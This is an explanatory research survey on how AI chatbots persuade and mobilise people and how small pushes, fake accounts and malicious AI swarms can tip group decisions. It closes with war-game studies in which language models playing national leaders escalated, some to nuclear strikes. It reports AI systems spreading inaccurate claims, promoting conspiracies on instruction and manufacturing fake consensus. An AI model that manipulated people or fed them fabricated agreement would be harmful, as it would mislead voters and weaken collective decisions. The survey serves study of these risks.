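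The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters improved to 9.7 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Across the first two studies, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. But these were typed conversations between strangers, and a friend or family doctor might have been more persuasive than any debater.

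### Getting people to act

Collective decisions depend on what people do, and people who change their rating of an issue may not act any differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Conversations with an AI, averaging seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

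The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first experiment (r = 0.05) and too weak to distinguish from zero in the second. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Changing opinions and mobilizing supporters thus seem to be separate skills, and an AI that is bad at the first may still be good at the second.

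Results were similar when the aim was to raise money. The 2026 contest with human experts ended with a fundraising trial in which 18 canvassers from a firm that had collected for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but the sums were small, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently when they have more to lose.

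Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with and without instructions to manipulate people. In the public policy task, the instructions made no significant difference, and both versions outperformed one-sided information cards. In the health task, people who talked to the version without the instructions were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards.

Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging outsiders and raising doubts about people's surroundings were correlated with more change in belief. These correlations may not be causal, since the model may have appealed to guilt because a conversation was already going badly. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a machine must find hidden psychological weaknesses to influence people.

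### Facts, true and false

Much of the chatbots' success in changing opinions comes from the amount of information they supply. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Providing facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

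The contest with debaters supports the same conclusion. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

Facts about the issue were the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign petitions, though they still raised signing by 16.2 points. A combination of all the approaches was the most effective, raising it by 23.7 points. The mechanism behind changed opinions therefore doesn't explain changed behaviour very well, and nobody has yet found one that does.

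Many of the models' claims were inaccurate. The 2025 team checked 466,769 claims, mostly by machine, and rated 81% as accurate. Accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to argue from facts, and 78% of the time otherwise. Nature Asia (2025) reports in its summary of the election experiments that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

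The chatbots' false claims seem to be a by-product of how much they say rather than the reason they persuade. In the 2025 study, telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. False claims also did little to damage the chatbots' credibility. In the 2026 contest, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied (r = 0.05).

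This is also why the technology can correct mistakes. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and followed participants for two months. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to theories about events still in progress, when a correction is most useful.

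Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people were not inherently less susceptible to a misleading AI than to an informative one. However, debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the false persuasion. A simple instruction to say only accurate things also made the chatbot much worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote them.

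Those safeguards depend on whoever controls the chatbot. A propagandist won't tell it to be accurate, and can choose a model that doesn't refuse. The later corrections are more encouraging, because they worked on people whom the AI had already misled. But the researchers made sure that everyone who needed a correction saw one, and a newspaper can't ensure that.

### Whether a small specialised model would do

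A system with fewer abilities might be less persuasive than these general-purpose models, but the effect of size is modest. An early study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), compared single messages written by 24 models, using 25,982 participants. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and their small advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic.

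Model size matters more in conversation. Among models that the 2025 team had trained identically for chat, persuasion rose by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. But size made no reliable difference among models that companies had trained in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the gain the team expected from a model with a hundred times the computing power of the largest then available.

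Training a model specifically to persuade is therefore the obvious way to make up for small size, and the 2025 team tried it on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta small enough to run on a laptop. They used two methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment.
- In reward modelling, the small model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most.

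Reward modelling raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with GPT-4o as of August 2024 or slightly better. But the second model, which chose the small model's words, was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the combined system is not clearly the specialised persuader that the claim needs. Imitation, which would have put the skill into the small model itself, added only 0.26 points across the two open models tested, an effect indistinguishable from zero.

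Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had more success with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Their small models became significantly more persuasive, but they trained and tested these models in artificial environments built from records of people persuading one another. Results from such environments are weaker evidence than a trial with live participants.

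The small Llama model achieved about 6 points without special training in persuasion, around two-thirds of GPT-4o's result. It is still a general-purpose model, although a weak one by 2026 standards. Its results suggest that an AI can be persuasive even if it is much less capable than the leading systems.

A narrow AI persuader may not need broad knowledge, because the 2026 contest suggests that its claims need not be true. The total number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. An operator who cared about a single referendum could write several hundred plausible claims in advance and have a simple program choose among them. None of these experiments tested such a program, so we can only infer that it would work. There is much stronger evidence that a general model can persuade people when it is given one narrow job.

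One supposed advantage of such systems is that they can tell every voter something different. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 personal data about its readers and found that tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached much the same conclusion. They tried three forms of personalisation, one of which used nine pieces of demographic and political information, and these added an average of 0.43 points. Matz and colleagues (2024), however, did find an advantage for messages that matched readers' psychological profiles. Overall, most of the benefit of talking to people separately seems to come from being able to respond to what they say, with very little coming from personal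 data about them.

### How long it lasts

Follow-up surveys agree fairly well about the first month or so.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | More than a month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues | Five weeks | About 38% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Five to ten months | About 15% |

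The figure for Chen and colleagues is based on their effect falling from about 13 points to about 5. On a finer scale that averaged three questions, 57% of the effect remained, so the share that lasts depends partly on how researchers measure opinion. In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

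Most of the loss seems to come early. If people kept 40% of the change each month, only 1% would remain after five months, and the actual figure was well above that. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and questions. They also tested only one or a few conversations. Someone who consults a chatbot every day might never have time to return to their earlier view, or might stop being influenced by it, and there isn't yet good evidence on which is more likely.

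The part of the effect that lasted counters the common objection that participants only tell researchers what the researchers want to hear, because few people would still be trying to please a researcher ten months later.

### Getting people to listen

A more serious objection is that the participants were paid. In both the 2025 experiments and the debating contest, they could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee. Most stayed longer, for an average of seven exchanges in 2025. But they had signed up to take surveys. In the election experiments they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia notes that the effects might not recur in real politics.

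Chen and colleagues measured how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot by placing an advert on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two statements. From this they estimated that showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advert. The chatbot comes out cheaper only because they cautiously assumed that an advert keeps 1% of its experimental effect in real life, while a chatbot keeps all of its own. The 1% figure was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they surveyed. At the median guess of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot.

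### From one conversation to a whole electorate

The change in a population's average opinion is roughly

change = effect × share of people reached × share of the effect that lasts

In a hypothetical case where an AI has a 10-point effect on the voters it reaches, reaches 5% of voters, and 40% of the effect remains on election day, the overall effect would be 10 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. The estimate by Chen and colleagues is smaller still, since 57,000 votes among 130 million adults is about 0.04 points.

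If the 0.2 points translated fully into votes, which is also a generous assumption, 20,000 people in an electorate of 10 million would switch sides. In a two-candidate race, the gap would change by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 points. That would not change the result of most national elections, and a rival campaign with a similar chatbot could cancel it. But a shift of that size would easily have been enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, where 537 votes out of almost six million decided the American presidency.

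Timing and reach could change the figure considerably. If the conversations took place the night before the vote, nearly all of the effect would remain and the change would be about 0.5 points. Reach matters even more. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so the companies that run them don't have to pay to reach people. If one of these companies reached half the electorate and the other invented numbers stayed the same, the change would be 2 points. A model with a slight, unintended lean to one side might affect each person less, but it would reach the same audience.

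Many political acts, unlike votes, don't need a majority to succeed. If a chatbot raised the share of people willing to join a protest by 10 points, the original invented figures would again give 20,000 people out of 10 million. This would hardly show in an opinion poll, but a crowd of that size outside a ministry could start a national crisis. The petition experiments make it plausible that AI can get people who already agree to act. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, so the experiments are weak evidence about who would turn up to a protest and face the police.

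## How small pushes change group decisions, in models and experiments

Whether a crowd outside a ministry goes home by evening or grows tenfold depends less on what first brought people there than on how everyone else reacts to them. Social scientists were studying such reactions long before chatbots existed, using simple mathematical models and small groups of paid volunteers. Their work mainly concerns the second of the four steps, spread to a collective decision, and occasionally correction. Most of it involves no AI, or only programs of a few lines, and the worst harm to any participant was losing a bonus payment.

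### Majority votes and shared errors

Suppose 101 people vote on whether a bridge is safe. Each has a 55% chance of being right, and they judge independently. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101

which comes to about 84%. The French mathematician Condorcet published the principle in 1785, and it is a standard argument for letting many people decide. Now suppose they all read the same misleading summary of the engineers' report, and each person's chance of being right falls to 49%. The majority is then right only about 42% of the time. A loss of six points per person has halved the reliability of the group.

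Larger groups exaggerate the difference.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 84% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 26% |
| 10,001 | Almost 100% | 2% |

In experiments, talking to a chatbot shifted people's opinions by more than six points on average, but the experiments did not measure accuracy. Spread over a whole electorate, the effect would be much smaller. If each voter's accuracy fell by 0.2 points, from 55% to 54.8%, a majority of 101 voters would still be right about 83% of the time. In this model, a small push matters only when the average voter's accuracy is already close to 50%.

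The voters in the table still make their mistakes separately. If all 101 simply copied one source, they would be worth a single voter, like the three officers who repeat one warning program's verdict. For numerical estimates there is a convenient formula for the cases in between. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then n people are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand people are worth about ten. A chatbot or news feed that everyone uses could therefore make a group less wise even if it were as accurate as the average user. It would have to be considerably better than its users to make up for the lost independence.

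### Seeing what other people think

Most people adjust their views after seeing what others think, rather than copying a source outright. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) with 144 students in Zurich, who sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates they saw the group's average, everybody's individual answers, or nothing. The researchers paid them for being close to the truth, so they had no reason to conform for its own sake.

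The groups' first guesses were fairly accurate when combined using the geometric mean, which gives very high guesses less weight than the ordinary mean does. On the question about murders, the correct answer was 198. The geometric mean of the first guesses was 174, but the ordinary mean was 838 because a few people guessed far too high. Across all the questions, the geometric mean was closer to the truth than the individual guesses in 77% of cases, compared with 21% for the ordinary mean.

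When students could see other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. A simple identity connects these two results:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Collective error here is the squared distance between the group's average guess and the truth, and diversity is the variance of the guesses. If diversity falls while collective error stays the same, individual guesses must have become more accurate on average. So the students learned from one another, although the group's average guess barely improved.

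The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its findings. Social influence didn't make the group's average worse, and the collective error fell slightly. But the guesses changed so that the truth lay closer to the edge of their range, and an outsider who consulted the group would have been more likely to overlook it. The students also became more confident. A group that becomes more confident without becoming more accurate sees less reason to check its answer, so it may be less likely to correct a mistake.

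Later work found that social influence can also help. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that it reliably improved a group's estimates in decentralised networks, where nobody has much more influence than anyone else. In centralised networks it made the estimates worse, according to *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, Northwestern University's summary of the research. A chatbot that millions of people consult is in some ways like the person at the centre of such a network, though none of these experiments included a chatbot.

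*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced the Zurich results with a mathematical model and concluded that social influence can't be called good or bad in general, because its effect depends on how diverse and accurate the group was to begin with. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* takes a similar approach to the conflicting experiments. Convergence does little to help a group whose errors already cancel out, but if the group is far off, a few well-informed people may pull it closer to the right answer.

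### A riot of one hundred and a riot of one

Everyone in Zurich answered at the same time, but riots, strikes and bank runs develop in sequence, and many people join only after enough others have. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, described each person by a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. In a riot, people with a lot to lose have high thresholds because the risk of arrest falls as the riot grows.

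Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, which brings in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends with a single rioter, because nobody will join when only one person is rioting. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

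In general, let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. The crowd's average threshold says little about where that point lies. An observer who knew that the average person was reluctant to riot couldn't conclude that the square was safe.

Granovetter's second crowd also shows what a fake participant could do. Suppose a program posts a convincing video in which a second person appears to be smashing windows. Both people with a threshold of 2 now think that two others have joined, so they join too. The three real rioters and one fake one are enough to draw in the people with thresholds of 3 and 4, and soon all 100 are rioting. The program only has to change people's count of the crowd, which is much easier than changing their opinion of the government.

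Real people don't follow their thresholds so exactly, and this turns out to matter. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person a probability of joining,

p = 1 / (1 + eᵐ⁽ᵀ⁻ᴸ⁾)

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already taking part, and a smaller m means more erratic behaviour. They mostly used m = 0.2, at which people depart from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. They then simulated groups of 100 whose thresholds varied around an average of 25, with a spread that Granovetter had identified as critical. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With the small errors, every group reached full participation within 25 rounds, because sooner or later somebody acted out of turn and bridged the gap. (In the example with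 thresholds from 0 to 99, errors made the outcome only modestly more predictable.)

If a large crowd is ready to riot, somebody will probably start the riot anyway, so a planted instigator mostly affects when it starts. This weakens the case for blaming AI for what large crowds do. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that accidental instigators may help explain unexpected uprisings like the Arab Spring.

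Unlike in larger groups, outcomes in simulated groups of ten stayed hard to predict even after 100 rounds. Macy and Evtushenko conclude that the exact mix of thresholds still matters for small groups with little time. A cabinet or a crew at a warning station fits that description better than an electorate does. In such a group, one adviser who speaks up early because of something on a screen might change the decision.

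### How large a committed minority has to be

Macy and Evtushenko point out that Granovetter's article included no empirical test. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the related idea of a critical mass, the size at which a minority can overturn what everyone else does. According to *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, where Centola worked, the researchers assembled ten groups of 20 people online and paid them to agree on a linguistic norm, in effect a shared name. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers sent in confederates to promote a different one.

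Minorities that reached the critical mass consistently overturned the established norm. Yang and Sandberg put the critical mass in these experiments at around 25% of the group. So a group can keep its norm when facing a minority of one size and abandon it when the minority is slightly larger, much as Granovetter's model would suggest.

To make up a quarter of a group, an operator needs one fake member for every three real ones. An operator could cheaply add 100 fake accounts to a forum with 300 regular users, but an electorate of ten million would require more than three million, which would be expensive. Those accounts would also have to be visible to everybody. The participants had no reason to care which name won as long as they agreed on one. People are far more attached to their party or religion, so 25% is probably too low a figure for politics.

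### Cascades

People in a riot follow others because there is safety in numbers. People may also follow others who seem to know something, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modeled in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An information cascade is a series of decisions in which each person copies earlier choices and ignores their own information. Even sensible people can start one.

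Suppose doctors decide, one after another, whether a new drug works. Both answers are equally likely at the start. Each doctor has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier doctors chose, but not their evidence.

1. The first doctor has nothing else to go on and follows the evidence.
2. The second does the same if the evidence agrees with the first doctor's choice. If it doesn't, the two cancel out and the second doctor tosses a coin.
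3. If the first two made the same choice, the third doctor follows them even if the private evidence points the other way, because two matching choices outweigh it.

The fourth doctor knows that the third would have made that choice regardless, so it adds no information, and the fourth is in exactly the same position as the third. From here on everyone copies. The chance that the first two doctors both choose correctly is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and the chance that both choose wrongly is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. Otherwise they split and the process starts afresh with the next two. The share of cascades that end up wrong is therefore

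0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.25

If doctors with balanced evidence followed their own instead of tossing a coin, the chance of the group settling on the wrong choice would be about 16%. A majority of 101 doctors voting independently on the same evidence would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times. The doctors who choose in sequence have that evidence between them, but after the first few choices, their decisions no longer reveal it.

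If somebody puts a fake doctor at the front of the queue to make the wrong choice, the share of wrong cascades rises from 25% to about 74%. With two fake doctors, it rises to 100%, because the first real doctor already sees two matching choices. So two fake accounts can decide what a thousand people do, if they come first and everybody believes they are real.

Moderate suspicion gives people very little protection in this model. Suppose they think that each early choice may come from a fake account, which is equally likely to support either side. By the same arithmetic, they would still follow two matching choices unless they thought the chance of a fake was about 48% or more. Suspicion that strong would also make them ignore a great many honest doctors.

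But cascades are easy to break as well as to start, because they rest on little evidence. After two matching choices, the chance that the crowd is right is about 75%, and it stays there even after two thousand doctors have chosen, since the later ones only copied. One piece of public information, no more reliable than each doctor's own evidence, is enough to make private evidence count again. Suppose a public trial, also right 70% of the time, contradicts the crowd. The chance that the crowd is right drops to about 57%, and the next doctor whose own evidence agrees with the trial will put it at 36% and break away.

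This correction depends on people understanding that a long run of copied choices proves little. If the eleventh doctor mistakes ten copied choices for ten independent opinions, the odds that the crowd is right seem to be 4,800 to 1. The trial lowers them only to about 2,000 to 1, so the doctor still follows the crowd. A correction that would work on people who reason well about cascades may therefore do nothing for people who simply count how many others made each choice.

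In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997), students guessed in turn which of two urns a ball had come from. Cascades formed often, including wrong ones. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) used much longer sequences and found that cascades kept collapsing and re-forming. Groups switched from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse. People seem to trust their own evidence more than the cascade model predicts, which makes them less likely to follow the crowd and helps correct its mistakes.

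Early choices may have a longer-lasting effect when there is no right answer to rediscover. Lorenz and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which showing people how often others had downloaded each song could turn almost any song of average quality into a hit.

Another simple safeguard is to have everyone vote independently before seeing other people's votes. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020) argues that seeing others' votes helps a group if its members have done this, and harms it if they haven't. A planted first speaker has much less influence on a committee that collects written opinions before anybody speaks. Social media does the reverse by showing readers the number of likes before they have formed an opinion.

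### Who sees whom

In the models and experiments so far, everyone could see everyone else, or at least a random sample. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019), in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, studied what happens when people see different parts of the group. They recruited 2,520 people through an online labour marketplace to play a voting game in groups of 24, with 12 players assigned to each of two parties. For four minutes, players could change their voting intention while watching a poll of a few other players. A party needed 60% of the final vote to win. Winners earned the full bonus and losers a quarter of it, but if neither party reached 60%, nobody got a bonus. Players therefore wanted their own party to win but preferred losing to deadlock.

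In the basic version, every player's poll showed three members of each party. Neither side had an advantage, and one of the parties reached 60% in 55% of the games.

The researchers then changed only who saw whom. Every player in the two parties, here called Yellow and Purple, still saw six others and was seen by six. Each of the 12 Yellow players saw four Yellows and two Purples. So did six of the Purple players, while the other six saw only Purples. As a result, 18 of the 24 players saw a Yellow majority, although the parties were the same size and every player had the same reach. Purple wasted much of its influence on people who already agreed with it. The paper calls this information gerrymandering because politicians who draw electoral districts use the same trick.

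With an imbalance of that size, the favoured party won more games than its opponent and took 57% of the votes on average, and as many as 67% in one game. A seven-point shift is considerable, given that nobody in the experiment received a false statement or an argument.

The team also tested bots, extremely narrow programs that declared for their party whatever the polls showed. Six bots in favourable positions gave their side an average of 53% of the votes, a small but reliable gain, but did not significantly increase its chance of winning. The bots made up a quarter of the players, the same share that was enough to overturn a norm in Centola's groups. The results probably differ because the voters had opposing interests, whereas nobody in Centola's groups minded which name the group used.

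The bots did more damage to agreement. With bots placed to help one side, some party reached 60% in only 18% of games, down from 55%. With bots placed evenly for both sides, their effects on the vote count cancelled out, as people often say will happen when rival campaigns have similar tools, but every game ended in deadlock and both sides lost.

A four-minute game played for a small bonus only loosely resembles politics. Most elections also don't require 60% of the vote, so a better comparison may be a treaty or a constitutional amendment, where failing to agree leaves the old situation in place. Stewart and colleagues looked for similar patterns outside the laboratory and found significant imbalances in bill co-sponsorship records from six of eight European parliamentary chambers, and in online political discussion before American elections. The online imbalance leaned Republican among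 blogs in 2004 and on Twitter in 2010, and Democratic in people's news sources in 2016. In their model, imbalances of this size shift votes by more than ten points, but the researchers didn't measure whether any real vote changed.

A feed-ranking program could plausibly produce such an imbalance without anyone intending it, so this experiment is relevant to feeds in a way the chatbot experiments are not.

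### Swarms and fake consensus

Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues argued in *Science* in 2026 that language models can now play the roles of planted rioters, early choosers and stubborn voters at scale. Their paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (first released in 2025), defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to people's reactions, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

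Older networks of fake accounts repeated the same message on a schedule, and platforms caught them because independent people rarely behave so alike. A swarm of AI personas could give each one its own slang, posting times and opinions on topics such as football. One operator might run thousands of these personas, test many versions of a message and spread the one that worked best.

The central danger they describe is what they call synthetic consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to think. If a hundred personas in a gardening forum, a veterans' group and a parents' chat all express doubt about the same electoral commission, a reader will see agreement among very different people. In the formula for correlated errors, the errors of personas run by one operator have a correlation of 1, so together the personas are worth a single opinion. The reader cannot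 know that they share an operator and counts each one as a separate opinion.

The article then describes further harms. Swarms could harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life, and could fill the web with text that later language models learn from. At the extreme, growing doubt about courts and election officials could lead people to accept postponing a vote or rejecting its result. Society would then have failed to correct its original mistake as well as to avoid it.

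Schroeder and colleagues present all this as conditional, and their article contains no new data. It cites studies in which AI tools let propagandists produce more without losing credibility, and in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans. It also cites laboratory evidence that chatbots can change deeply held beliefs. These studies test separate capabilities, and none of them measured what a swarm does to a community. The historical example also weakens the case for alarm, since Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held back human operators, which may be true but is a prediction.

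*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, still describes the full capabilities of such swarms as emerging rather than entrenched. It considers it more likely in the near term that AI will provide scale while people provide local knowledge, credibility and judgement. That would be misuse, because humans would still do the planning.

The models above support part of the swarm argument, since they show that false signals about what others think can move a group even when nobody's underlying views have changed. They also suggest that a swarm would need to act early, be very large compared with the number of real members, or be well placed in the network. It would be too late to act early in a national debate that has gone on for years, and it could not grow to a quarter of an electorate. A new rumour in a small online community is a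 much easier target.

Schroeder and colleagues doubt that friendly swarms could cancel out hostile ones, because outrage spreads better than civility and honest campaigners can't impersonate people. The voting game gives another reason for doubt: bots on both sides left the players unable to agree on anything. Schroeder and colleagues prefer to make manipulation harder, for example by watching continuously for suspicious coordination and by letting people prove that they are human without revealing their names, though they admit that attackers would adapt. They also note that platforms have some incentive to act, because users who think they are surrounded by bots may leave.

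Exposing fake accounts does not always solve the problem either, because some operators may be happy to be caught. People who learn that many of the accounts in a debate were fake may start to dismiss the real ones, as very suspicious doctors would in the cascade model.

### When machines help a group

Similar techniques can improve collective decisions. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) gave groups of about 20 people a puzzle in which every player had to choose a different colour from their neighbours. In some groups, three players were bots. Groups with centrally placed bots that occasionally chose at random took less than half as long to solve the puzzle as groups without bots.

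In such a puzzle, a group can get stuck in an arrangement that no single player can improve, although a better one exists. According to Macy and Evtushenko, random mistakes help by moving the group out of that arrangement. The bots in the voting game, by contrast, held the group in place because they never changed their votes. Both kinds of bot had little or no intelligence. Whether they helped or harmed the group depended on how they behaved, where they were placed, and whether the players had a common goal.

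In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a language model as a mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question, and the model drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse. The members criticised the draft they had ranked highest, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those written by human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. Their own views also moved closer together.

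This is good evidence that AI can help people agree, at least among volunteers who discuss an issue for about an hour and don't have to live with the decision. It doesn't show that what they agreed on was true. The students in Zurich also converged and grew more confident, without their group becoming more accurate. However, the Tessler group found that successful statements made room for minority objections, which a simple average of guesses cannot do.

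A mediator that many groups relied on would also have great influence over them. Whoever controlled it could slant each summary slightly in one direction, and every group would regard the result as its own conclusion. A human mediator could do this too, but only in one meeting at a time, whereas one model could slant thousands of meetings the same way.

Markets may be harder to manipulate. Yang and Sandberg mention a theoretical result about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices reflect their combined judgement. Somebody who tries to manipulate the price has to place bad bets, which gives better-informed traders a reason to bet against them and can even make the price more accurate. This only works if those traders have enough money and time to act. The market also rewards them for disagreeing with the crowd, whereas a person who tells a frightened meeting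 that the alarm is false usually gets no such reward.

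## Simulated crises and AI advice to military and political leaders

Unlike most collective decisions, a decision to launch nuclear weapons may leave people no time to notice a mistake before millions die. A missile can travel between continents in about half an hour, and in some countries one person has the authority to order an attack. A large nuclear exchange could become a global catastrophe within hours. To cause one, an AI would have to sway only the few people who make the decision, rather than an electorate.

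An AI would most likely influence military and political leaders by advising them. It might summarise intelligence, rank the options or predict the other side's next move. The danger depends on how bad the advice is and how readily people follow it, which researchers have mostly studied separately. They study the advice by having language models act as national leaders in simulated crises, and they study trust by giving people a task and a machine's suggestion, which is sometimes wrong.

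### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models govern eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. In each run, the same model played all eight. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model then described the consequences. The team tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for 150 runs in total.

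They scored every action for severity, from −2 for a peaceful gesture to 60 for a nuclear strike. Among the models trained to be safe, GPT-3.5 escalated the most. In the neutral scenario, its average daily score per nation rose from about 10 to 26. No model de-escalated significantly over the two weeks in any scenario.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, nuclear actions made up 0.1% to 0.2% of all actions. A run with GPT-3.5 contained nearly 600 actions, so the model averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per run in the neutral scenario.

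The most violent model was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training in following instructions and avoiding harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, and it once explained an attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues report its results separately because it was never a commercial product. But the contrast with GPT-4 suggests that safety training accounted for much of GPT-4's restraint, and Rivera and colleagues cite research in which people removed such training fairly easily.

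These results don't show whether human leaders would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China that had two moves and no nuclear options. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or only asked for a team's actions. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and changing the players' backgrounds didn't change the models' behaviour as it should have. Later papers sometimes cite this work as showing that models are more aggressive than experts, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

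### Newer models in nuclear crises

All the models in those two studies are long out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went like this:

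1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action.
2. It announced what it intended to do, then privately chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.
3. Both actions took effect at once, and the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap.
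4. Any action at a nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made it one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

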